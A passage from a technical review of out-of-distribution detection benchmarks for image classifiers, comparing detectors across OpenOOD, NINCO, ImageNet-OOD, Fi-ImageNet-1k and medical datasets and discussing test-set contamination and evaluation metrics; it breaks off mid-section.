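ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it that takes less compute. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from 980 other classes of the full ImageNet collection. NINCO has 5,879 pictures that its makers selected by hand, because earlier test sets contained objects from the ImageNet-1K classes by mistake. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), cleaning 11 test sets of such mistakes lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. SVHN contains house numbers and Places365 contains scenery.

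OpenOOD sets any adjustable detector setting, such as k, to the value that gives the highest AUROC on validation pictures. For ImageNet-1K, these are 5,000 familiar pictures and 1,763 from OpenImage-O. The OpenImage-O pictures come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning is slightly easier than in a real application, where nobody knows the source of the strange pictures. Zhang and colleagues also published code that scores a new detector in a few lines, and a public leaderboard that anyone can submit results to.

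The changes reversed some of the first version's findings. On ImageNet near-OOD, nearest neighbours had led MSP by 80.8 to 69.3, but in version 1.5 it trails by 71.1 to 76.0. This is probably mainly because the near-OOD test sets are different. The first version's sets included iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O, the last of which is biased against MSP. Version 1.5 drops ImageNet-O and moves the other two to far-OOD, where nearest neighbours still beats MSP.

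Outlier exposure's score rose instead, from 76.4 to 94.8 on CIFAR-10 near-OOD. Yang and colleagues had used all of Tiny ImageNet's training images as outliers, including some that show CIFAR classes, so the classifier learned to be unsure about classes it was supposed to recognise. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues selected 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the familiar classes nor the test classes. The first paper's conclusion that extra data "seems not necessary" therefore depended on an unsuitable choice of data.

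Other researchers can reproduce the newer figures. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reimplemented six of the detectors on the same ResNet-50, and four came within 0.02 points of the published near-OOD scores. Far-OOD scores differed by up to 1.3 points, apparently because the test sets did not contain exactly the same pictures.

### No detector is best everywhere

The table gives AUROC in per cent, so random guessing scores 50. LogitNorm is a training method that limits overconfidence by rescaling the logits to a fixed length, and all the other methods are post-hoc.

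| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
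| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

A researcher who tested post-hoc detectors only on CIFAR-10 would have discarded ASH, the one that works best on ImageNet-1K. ASH ranks first there for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but on CIFAR-10 it is about 13 points below MSP on near-OOD. Nearest neighbours is the best post-hoc detector for near-OOD on CIFAR-10, but it is 5 points below MSP on ImageNet-1K.

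Nineteen post-hoc detectors have scores on both datasets. For near-OOD images, Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.19, so about 40% of detector pairs change order. With 19 detectors, a τ this low can't be distinguished from no relationship. The slight agreement comes from detectors that do badly on both datasets, and among the ten best on CIFAR-10, τ is −0.11. For far-OOD images, τ across all nineteen is 0.13.

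CIFAR-100 is a much better guide to ImageNet-1K than CIFAR-10 is, although both use equally small pictures and the same network. Its near-OOD ranking has a τ of 0.52 with ImageNet-1K's, higher than its τ of 0.39 with CIFAR-10's. Small pictures are therefore probably not the reason CIFAR-10's ranking transfers poorly, and the number of classes may matter more. The features of ten classes can form well-separated clusters, which makes distance to a cluster informative, but when there are hundreds of classes, many of them similar, an unfamiliar animal can easily fall between two familiar ones. ImageNet-200's ranking agrees best with ImageNet-1K's, with a τ of 0.68, but the two benchmarks use the same OOD pictures, so this is little evidence that the agreement would hold on new test data.

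Training methods follow a similar pattern. RotPred, which also teaches the network to recognise how far a picture has been rotated, scores 92.7 on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the highest of any method without outlier data. On ImageNet-1K it scores 76.5, half a point above MSP. For some of these methods, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network on ImageNet-1K for only 30 passes through the data, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. The short fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because LogitNorm also scores below MSP on ImageNet-200 near-OOD (82.7 to 83.3), where every network was trained from scratch.

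Averages over several test sets also hide cases where the ranking of detectors reverses. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the far-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K separately for each test set. Mahalanobis scores 89.8 on Textures, compared with 82.4 for MSP, but 63.7 on iNaturalist, where MSP scores 88.4. Mahalanobis seems to detect unusual surface patterns well but unknown species poorly.

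Detector performance also depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with vision transformers, ASH and ReAct became much worse, while relative Mahalanobis improved. The transformers were about 5 points more accurate on ImageNet but not clearly better at detection, perhaps because researchers had designed most of the detectors for networks like ResNet. Even a small change of task, such as estimating ages from face photographs, can change how the detectors rank. On that task, energy scored 45 on textures and 64 on scenery, while MSP scored 58 and 40.

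### Near-OOD and far-OOD

On ImageNet-1K, the best near-OOD score of any post-hoc detector on an ordinarily trained network is 78.2, and the best far-OOD score is 95.7. Part of this gap exists because ImageNet's test sets were sorted into near and far by difficulty. The gap is small or absent on the CIFAR datasets, whose test sets were sorted by content. On CIFAR-100, nine of the nineteen detectors score higher on near-OOD pictures than on far-OOD ones (MSP scores 80.3 and 77.8), so pictures that look very different to a person are not always easier for a detector.

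The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings of the nineteen detectors on ImageNet-1K agree only weakly (τ = 0.26), although Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as roughly proportional and say progress on one is likely to help with the other. ViM, for example, beats MSP by 7.5 points on far-OOD but loses to it by 3.9 on near-OOD. Most earlier papers used test sets that would now count as far-OOD, so the field may have selected detectors for the easier problem.

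A newer detector built on CLIP, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), has a similar gap. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it scores 100.0 on MNIST digits but 91.8 on CIFAR-100, so the digits are no longer useful for comparing good detectors. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, it scores 96.7 on Textures and 84.2 on NINCO.

### Altered training pictures and outlier data

AugMix, a method from generalisation research, blends each training picture with distorted copies of itself. On ImageNet-1K, it raises MSP's near-OOD score from 76.0 to 77.5 and ASH's from 78.2 to 82.2, the highest in version 1.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training pictures make a network rely less on shortcuts, which an unfamiliar picture might also contain.

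They conclude that altering training images helps detection, but their results support this mainly on ImageNet-1K, where five of the six methods they tried raise MSP's near-OOD score. On ImageNet-200, four of the six lower it, and only AugMix raises ASH's. On this evidence, AugMix is a good choice, but altering training images in general does not reliably improve detection.

Outlier exposure helps most when the extra pictures resemble the test pictures. On CIFAR-100 it scores 88.3 for near-OOD, 7 points above the best method without outliers. The extra pictures come from ImageNet, and so does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. For far-OOD it scores 81.4, while relative Mahalanobis scores 82.9 without extra data. On ImageNet-200 it scores 1.5 points higher than MSP on near-OOD and 1.1 points lower on far-OOD. Nobody has shown that the approach works on ImageNet-1K, where it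 is difficult to find outliers that do not overlap with the test classes.

### Full-spectrum detection

The standard benchmarks draw their familiar test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so they cannot show whether a detector would wrongly flag the sketched horse. In full-spectrum detection, the detector should also accept familiar classes in a new style as familiar. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues add three sets of such pictures: the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, 10,000 pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions, and ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as paintings, toys and other renditions.

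In the earlier eight-picture example, the familiar picture scored higher in 12 of 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose the familiar group also includes two sketched horses, with scores of 0.45 and 0.25. The unfamiliar pictures scored 0.85, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the sketches add eight pairs and score higher in only three of them. The AUROC falls to 15 of 24 pairs, or 0.63, because the test now counts the detector's mistakes on sketches, even though the detector has not changed.

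On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lose more than 10 points on near-OOD:

| AUROC (%) on ImageNet-1K | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

GradNorm uses the size of the gradients a picture produces in the final layer, and SHE compares a picture's features with a stored template for each class. MOS, a training method that first sorts pictures into broad groups of classes, has the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9 to 66.2. AugMix combined with SHE has the best full-spectrum near-OOD result, 69.7.

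The full-spectrum averages understate how poorly MSP handles the added pictures, because they include the original ones too. The full-spectrum test adds 50,000 pictures of familiar classes to the original 45,000. The additions are 30,000 restyled pictures from ImageNet-R, 10,000 newly collected ones from the rebuilt test set and 10,000 corrupted ones. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs on the original and added pictures, weighted by the size of each group. MSP's overall AUROC falls from 76.0 to 60.8, so its AUROC on the added pictures alone must be about 47. This means that MSP rates an added picture as less familiar than a picture of an unknown class slightly more than half the time.

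Zhang and colleagues argue that this is wrong because a person would not call a blurry dog something new, and because a flag may discard a correct answer. But by the same arithmetic, the classifier is right on only about 35% of the added pictures, so flagging most of them would be sensible for someone who has to act on its answers. Full-spectrum scores are most useful for a classifier that can recognise the restyled pictures, and less useful for this ResNet-50.

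Researchers disagree about which behaviour to reward. *MM++* (2026) counts the rebuilt test set, the corrupted pictures and the renditions as near-OOD, which a detector should flag, and lists NINCO as far-OOD. A detector that does well under those rules would do badly in the full-spectrum test.

### Scores in late 2026

In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare a new training method with 36 others on three of the suite's four benchmarks, leaving out ImageNet-1K. They expect that a photograph of a dog should also score fairly high for similar classes, such as wolf, while an unfamiliar picture that the network labels "dog" may not. They train one network as usual, then train a second to reproduce the first one's ranking of all the classes for each picture. The familiarity score is the largest logit minus the average of the others, which would be 4.5 for the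 dog in the three-class example and 3.5 for the car.

The table shows near-OOD AUROC. Its first two rows give the highest score among methods that use no outlier data, excluding AugMix and the five other methods that alter training images. The top-scoring method can differ between columns.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in version 1.5 | 92.7 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Best in late 2026 | 92.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
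| The new method | 91.9 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 |

Progress since 2023 has been slow, with gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points. The largest gain, on ImageNet-200, falls to 1.2 points if the comparison includes RegMixup, which blends training images and scored 84.1 with MSP in version 1.5. Outlier exposure, from 2019, still leads on both CIFAR datasets. Among methods that don't use outlier data, the new method has the best average but ranks first only on CIFAR-100. RankOOD, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, is best on ImageNet-200.

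The new method's gain also depends heavily on the dataset. With the same familiarity score, it improves on ordinary training by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet-200. CIFAR-10 is the outlier here, as it is in the ranking of post-hoc detectors.

Denipitiyage and colleagues write that even the best detectors wrongly flag about 30% of familiar pictures. This is roughly right for CIFAR-10 but too low for ImageNet-200, where even the best method in their table flags at least 50% of familiar pictures when it catches 95% of near-OOD ones.

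A detector can also work poorly with a particular training method. When Denipitiyage and colleagues used MSP with their CIFAR-10 network, its near-OOD AUROC was a respectable 87.6, but its FPR@95 was 100%, compared with 30% for their own score. Their training produces such large gaps between logits that many top probabilities round to 1, even for unfamiliar pictures. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar pictures therefore requires a threshold so high that the detector flags every familiar picture too.

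## NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k: what detection test images contain

OpenOOD's scores are meaningful only if the out-of-distribution test pictures show none of the classes the classifier was trained on. This is hard to guarantee for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover many everyday things. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) looked through 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets and found that many showed an ImageNet class, a problem they call contamination.

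Test images meant to be out-of-distribution can contain ImageNet classes in two ways. Sometimes a whole class overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, the scenery dataset Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases the label is new but the picture also contains an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

### How contamination penalises a good detector

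Suppose 40% of the pictures in an out-of-distribution test set show a known class. Detector A correctly accepts 95% of these and wrongly accepts 10% of the unfamiliar ones. Its true FPR@95 is 10%, but every accepted picture counts as an error, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 10 = 44%. Detector B uses a weaker network that overlooks objects in the background. It accepts 50% of the known-class pictures and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32%. B scores better than A, although it accepts twice as many unfamiliar pictures.

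Bitterwolf and colleagues show a real case of this, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognises the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepts the picture as in-distribution. A ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with so little confidence that the detector flags the picture as out-of-distribution, which the test counts as correct.

The table shows the contamination rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, alongside later scores from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Each score is the best that any of 21 detectors achieved on that set with EVA02-L, a large transformer. The last column uses only the pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues found to be clean.

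| Test set | Pictures showing an ImageNet class (%) | FPR@95, full set (%) | FPR@95, clean sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

SSB-hard supplies half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average on ImageNet, so those averages probably make detectors look somewhat worse than they are.

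The effect is smaller than in the example with detectors A and B. If 57% of Species is contaminated and the error rate falls from 40.2% to 15.1% without those pictures, the detector must have accepted about 59% of them, not 95%. Many of the known objects are probably small or half hidden, so a detector can miss them.

Contamination also affects comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from Species, the FPR@95 of one vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis. On seven of eleven test sets, cleaning changed which of the 21 detectors performed best with EVA02-L. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the clean samples contain only 151 to 383 pictures each.

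### NINCO: clean photographs and blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked all 5,879 pictures in NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") themselves, because they concluded that an automatic filter could only produce a clean and difficult test set if it could already solve out-of-distribution detection. They chose 64 classes, using dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy to rule out overlaps with ImageNet. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class "orangutan", even though the scientific name given for that class refers only to the Bornean species. They then went through each class picture by picture, with a network's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any picture in which an object from one of those classes was even partly visible, and any they were unsure about.

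Results for each of the 64 classes show where a detector fails. Mahalanobis with a vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet collection did best overall, but it still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels. Mahalanobis often did worse with other networks. Only relative Mahalanobis and a detector based on cosine similarity beat MSP fairly consistently.

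Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple images, called unit tests, such as plain black, white or grey images that a camera might produce if it failed or something covered the lens. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. So a detector that does well on difficult photographs can fail on images any person would reject, and detectors' rankings on one kind of test do not predict their rankings on the other.

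### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same collection

NINCO's pictures show new classes, but most come from different sources than ImageNet's pictures. A detector might therefore react to differences in how people took or selected the pictures. *ImageNet-OOD* reduces this risk by taking 31,807 pictures in 637 classes from the rest of the full ImageNet collection. Choosing classes that people can distinguish from the known ones took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled pictures took another six. The dataset excludes all living things because ImageNet's class hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For instance, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not listed as a parent class of "cattle".

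The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the familiar pictures are sketches of ImageNet classes instead of photographs.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against familiar sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
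| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. In the last column, every detector usually scores a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one, though MSP does so least often.

Even a small change to a picture can make a detector rate it as less familiar. After the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still gave the right answer with 98% confidence. But the detector ViM, which had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, rated the enlarged version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

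The researchers also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so a detector should score about 50 on any pair of datasets. The detectors scored about 50 on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones. They were apparently reacting to image properties unrelated to what the network has learned.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k: unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet

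*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from September 2026, uses test images even closer to the familiar data, taking them from mislabelled pictures in ImageNet's own validation set. A project called ReImageNet had relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a language model's description, reverse image search, the original label and examples of similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 962 pictures did show an ImageNet class and that 980 were too ambiguous to use. The remaining 655 make up the new test set. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

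The best of the 21 detectors accepts 65.0% of these pictures when used with EVA02-L, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The figure for DINOv3-7B, the best of the eight classifiers tested, is still 64.4%.

The test set's 655 pictures are enough to support this result, because the 95% margin of error on a rate of 65% is about 3.7 points, far less than the gap to NINCO. But they are too few to rank the best detectors with much confidence, since 11 of the 21 are within three points of one another on EVA02-L.

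A more serious limitation is that each picture is in the set because somebody once took it for an ImageNet class, so the 65% is a poor measure of how often a detector would accept an ordinary unfamiliar picture. More than half of the pictures (54.7%) show a close relative of the class on their original label, such as another breed or a similar instrument. These are harder, but they explain only part of the difference from NINCO. Using an MSP-like score, eight CLIP-style models accepted an average of 83.1% of the close relatives, 75.6% of the set's other pictures and 60.9% of NINCO.

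ImageNet's training set came from the same collection process and probably contains similar mistakes. If it includes Denison barbs labelled as electric rays, the network has learned to treat these fish as familiar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a document classifier had trained on memos but the test counted memos as unfamiliar. One detector's AUROC was 32.6%, well below guessing, and rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier. A few mislabelled fish would have a much weaker effect than a whole class of memos, and nobody has measured how many the ImageNet training set contains.

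*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also tests the finding that newer detectors hardly improve on MSP. ImageNet-OOD's results come from convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, a recent version of relative Mahalanobis that scales feature vectors to length 1 beats MSP's AUROC on seven of eight networks. Its lead is only 2.4 points on a ResNet-50, which fits the earlier finding, but 9.8 points on EVA02-L. A difference between datasets cannot explain this lead, because all the pictures come from ImageNet. Newer detectors can improve the recognition of new classes, but apparently only with the richer features of a strongly pretrained network.

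### Recognising a new class or a particular dataset

Some researchers fit a detector using examples of unfamiliar pictures, usually taking some pictures from a dataset such as iNaturalist and testing on others from the same dataset. This guards against memorising individual pictures, but the detector may have learned only what iNaturalist looks like. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, from October 2026, measures how much of the reported gain comes from recognising the dataset. It fits each detector twice, once with examples from the test dataset and once with examples from all the other unfamiliar datasets, and uses the same test pictures both times.

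The table shows average AUROC in per cent over 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100.

| What the researchers fit | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| A linear rule on 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| A linear rule on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

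On ImageNet, the linear rule on all features appears to add 9.8 points, but it adds only 2.5 when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, it appears to add 13.7 points but loses 6.1 when the test dataset is new.

A control experiment showed that most of the inflation came from information about which classes the pictures resembled. The experiment used each picture's distance from every known class. One version kept the distances in a fixed order of classes, so a rule could learn, for example, that pictures from a certain dataset tend to be close to "daisy". The other version sorted the distances by size, which removed the information about which class each one belonged to. Sorting reduced the gap between the two tests from 8.3 points to 3.1 on ImageNet, and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

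For linear rules, the loss has a simple geometric form. Let Δ be the displacement in feature space from the average familiar picture to the average picture of the test dataset, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unfamiliar datasets. Fitting on those other datasets reduces the separation between familiar and unfamiliar scores, measured in standard deviations, by

‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ).

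If all the unfamiliar datasets lie in the same direction, θ is zero and no separation is lost; at 60 degrees, half is lost. On the ImageNet networks, the average cosine was 0.91 for rules that could not distinguish the classes and 0.42 for rules that could. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss.

This criticism does not apply to most of OpenOOD's results, because most of its detectors use unfamiliar pictures only to choose a setting, if at all. When the researchers chose a single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset, the gap between the two tests was at most 0.02 points on either benchmark. The problem arises when a detector uses unfamiliar pictures to fit more than one constant.

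### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar ones, an objection that better test pictures would not resolve. Their central example is a cat-versus-dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently call it a cat, although it looks like neither. MSP and similar detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, while Mahalanobis and similar detectors measure whether a picture's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the picture comes from a different source than the training data, so both can get that question wrong.

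They demonstrate this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy without having to learn what separates cats from dogs. Its features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis scored an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also make the opposite error, because an ImageNet photograph that shows several known objects makes a classifier's prediction uncertain even though the photograph is in-distribution. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the uncertainty-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 60%.

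They also consider the usual remedies. Averaging several networks shows where they disagree, but with enough familiar data they would all agree, even though unfamiliar pictures would still exist. Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar pictures that appear later. In one experiment, a network trained on cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets but lowered accuracy on familiar classes in altered pictures by more than 10%.

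To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They conclude that no detector using those features could do better. Ordinary detectors did much worse, which suggests that they miss useful information in the features. But Li and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same unfamiliar dataset, so part of its advantage may come from recognising that dataset. The gap probably overstates how much a detector could improve on pictures from an unknown source.

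Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings without the memo error. A classifier trained on the unfamiliar examples scored between 87% and 100%, and no ordinary detector matched it. In other fields, the features may contain little information that distinguishes unfamiliar examples from familiar ones. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, tested detectors in 264 settings. Every ordinary detector had a median AUROC within one point of guessing, and even linear classifiers trained on unfamiliar examples averaged 54.3%.

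The best reply to Li and colleagues is that people who use a classifier often need to know instead whether its prediction is wrong, and uncertainty is a reasonable guide to that. *ImageNet-OOD* also scored detectors on this task, where they should accept correct predictions and flag both new classes and misclassified familiar pictures. MSP scored 86.9%, ahead of every newer detector, and also came first in the other four comparisons. The largest logit had beaten MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but was 2.8 points behind here. It ranked misclassified familiar pictures higher than MSP did, but ranked the new classes no lower. This helps when the aim is to accept all familiar classes and does harm when the aim is to catch errors.

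This reply is a better defence of MSP than of the detectors designed to replace it, and it doesn't help with the aeroplane that a classifier confidently calls a cat. For such cases a model needs information about more than the familiar classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested this with CLIP-style models, which can compare a picture with any list of names. The detector compares a picture's similarity to the ImageNet names with its similarity to a second list, which names unfamiliar things. When the second list contained the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model accepted 6.0% of their pictures as familiar. With a list compiled without knowing the answers, mostly from a language model's suggestions, it accepted 51.2%. The model could therefore tell nearly all these objects from the ImageNet classes, but only when their names were on the list.

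## From everyday photographs to medicine, industry and new models: do detector rankings hold?

In OpenOOD, the ranking of detectors on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted their ranking on ImageNet. The two benchmarks differ in image size, number of classes, network and test images, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences changed the ranking. Other studies have varied the scale, subject or model more deliberately.

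### Larger datasets

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested detectors on six unfamiliar datasets. They added four open-set tests, in which a network learns some classes and has to flag others. They repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird species. The large tests contain both new classes and known classes that look different, such as corrupted photographs and the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R.

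The table gives average AUROC in per cent for the seven detectors with results at both scales. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the highest class probability.

| Detector | Small datasets | Large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 92.62 | 79.35 |
| Largest logit | 92.53 | 79.33 |
| Energy with ReAct | 91.92 | 78.81 |
| Largest logit with ReAct | 91.78 | 78.91 |
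| MSP | 91.61 | 78.11 |
| ODIN with ReAct | 88.74 | 75.74 |
| ODIN | 88.56 | 76.29 |

Seven detectors make 21 pairs, and only two of those pairs change order. One pair is energy with ReAct and the largest logit with ReAct, and the other is the two versions of ODIN. Kendall's τ is therefore 1 − 2 × 2/21 = 0.81.

That is far above the 0.19 for OpenOOD's nineteen detectors, but these seven are closely related. They do not include nearest neighbours and ASH, which swapped places so sharply in OpenOOD's rankings. The agreement also depends on which pictures count as unfamiliar in the large tests. On new classes alone, the top five detectors are within 0.1 points of one another. Energy's lead over MSP comes from pictures with a changed look, especially ImageNet-R, where Energy scores 87.0 and MSP 80.5. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, flagging those pictures counts as a mistake.

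A change in training altered the detector ranking more than the change of scale did. When Wang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with Mixup, which blends training images, MSP rose from fifth place to first and energy fell from first to fifth. The test images were the same, but nine of the 21 detector pairs changed order, so τ is only 0.14.

### Outlier exposure loses its lead

The ranking of the training methods changed completely. The next table uses the largest logit as the detector throughout and averages AUROC over ten tests at each scale, with cars and aircraft added to the large-scale tests. ARPL+CS learns reference points that represent "none of the known classes" and keeps pictures of those classes away from them.

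| Training method | Small datasets | Large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 79.1 |
| ARPL+CS | 93.9 | 80.3 |
| Ordinary training | 92.5 | 82.7 |

All three pairs are reversed, so τ is −1, though one in six random orders of three methods would do the same. (The large-scale figure for outlier exposure is the average of its ten published scores. The published average is slightly lower, at 78.9.)

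The extra training pictures explain more of this than the scale does. The large tests used scenes from Places. When 15 million web photographs were used instead, outlier exposure averaged only 74.0. Wang and colleagues found that detection was worse for unfamiliar test pictures that were farther from their nearest neighbours among the extra pictures. On CIFAR-10, the 15 million photographs did no better than the usual 300,000 random images, so a larger collection doesn't solve the problem.

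Outlier exposure also helped in some large-scale tests. With Places as the extra data, it beat ordinary training on new ImageNet classes, scoring 82.4 against 80.3 on the easier half and 75.6 against 75.1 on the harder half. Its largest loss was on birds, where it scored 79.2 against 88.3 on the easier new species, probably because pictures of scenery teach a network little about unfamiliar birds.

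### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

AUROC rewards a detector for flagging every sketch of a horse, even if the classifier would have labelled most of them correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA). At a given threshold,

OAA = (A + F) / (number of test pictures),

where A is the number of accepted pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and F is the number of flagged out-of-distribution pictures that it would have labelled wrongly.

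Suppose the test contains six ordinary animal photographs and four sketches, and the classifier correctly classifies five photographs and two sketches. A detector that flags all four sketches and nothing else has a perfect AUROC, but its OAA is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A detector that flags only the two misclassified sketches has an OAA of (7 + 2)/10 = 0.9.

Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 0.661 with ordinary training, the largest logit 0.658 and energy 0.655. These gaps are tiny, but MSP also came first with the other two training methods. MSP had a lower AUROC than both other detectors, so changing the metric can reverse the ranking on the same data. *ImageNet-OOD* found a similar reversal when it evaluated detectors on how well they caught wrong predictions.

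### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extends OpenOOD to medicine with three benchmarks built from 14 datasets, and evaluates 24 post-hoc detectors on them.

| Familiar data | What the classifier predicts | Changed look | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG: stained tumour tissue | dividing cell, look-alike or neither | other scanners | other cancers, in people and dogs | cervical and breast cells with other stains |
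| PhaKIR: videos of gallbladder removal | which instrument is visible, if any | smoke | other instruments and operations | bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3: brain MRI | healthy or Alzheimer's disease | another scanner, another type of MRI | strokes, tumours, CT scans | heart and abdomen |

The CT scans show the same patients as the MRI scans, so the correct labels are the same. Gutbrod and colleagues still count the CT scans as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to classify them reliably. They also want detectors to flag changes in image appearance, including those caused by a different scanner. A hospital often has too little data to make its classifier robust to such changes, so a warning may be the best it can get.

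The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* groups the detectors by the information they use. The table shows the average AUROC of each group.

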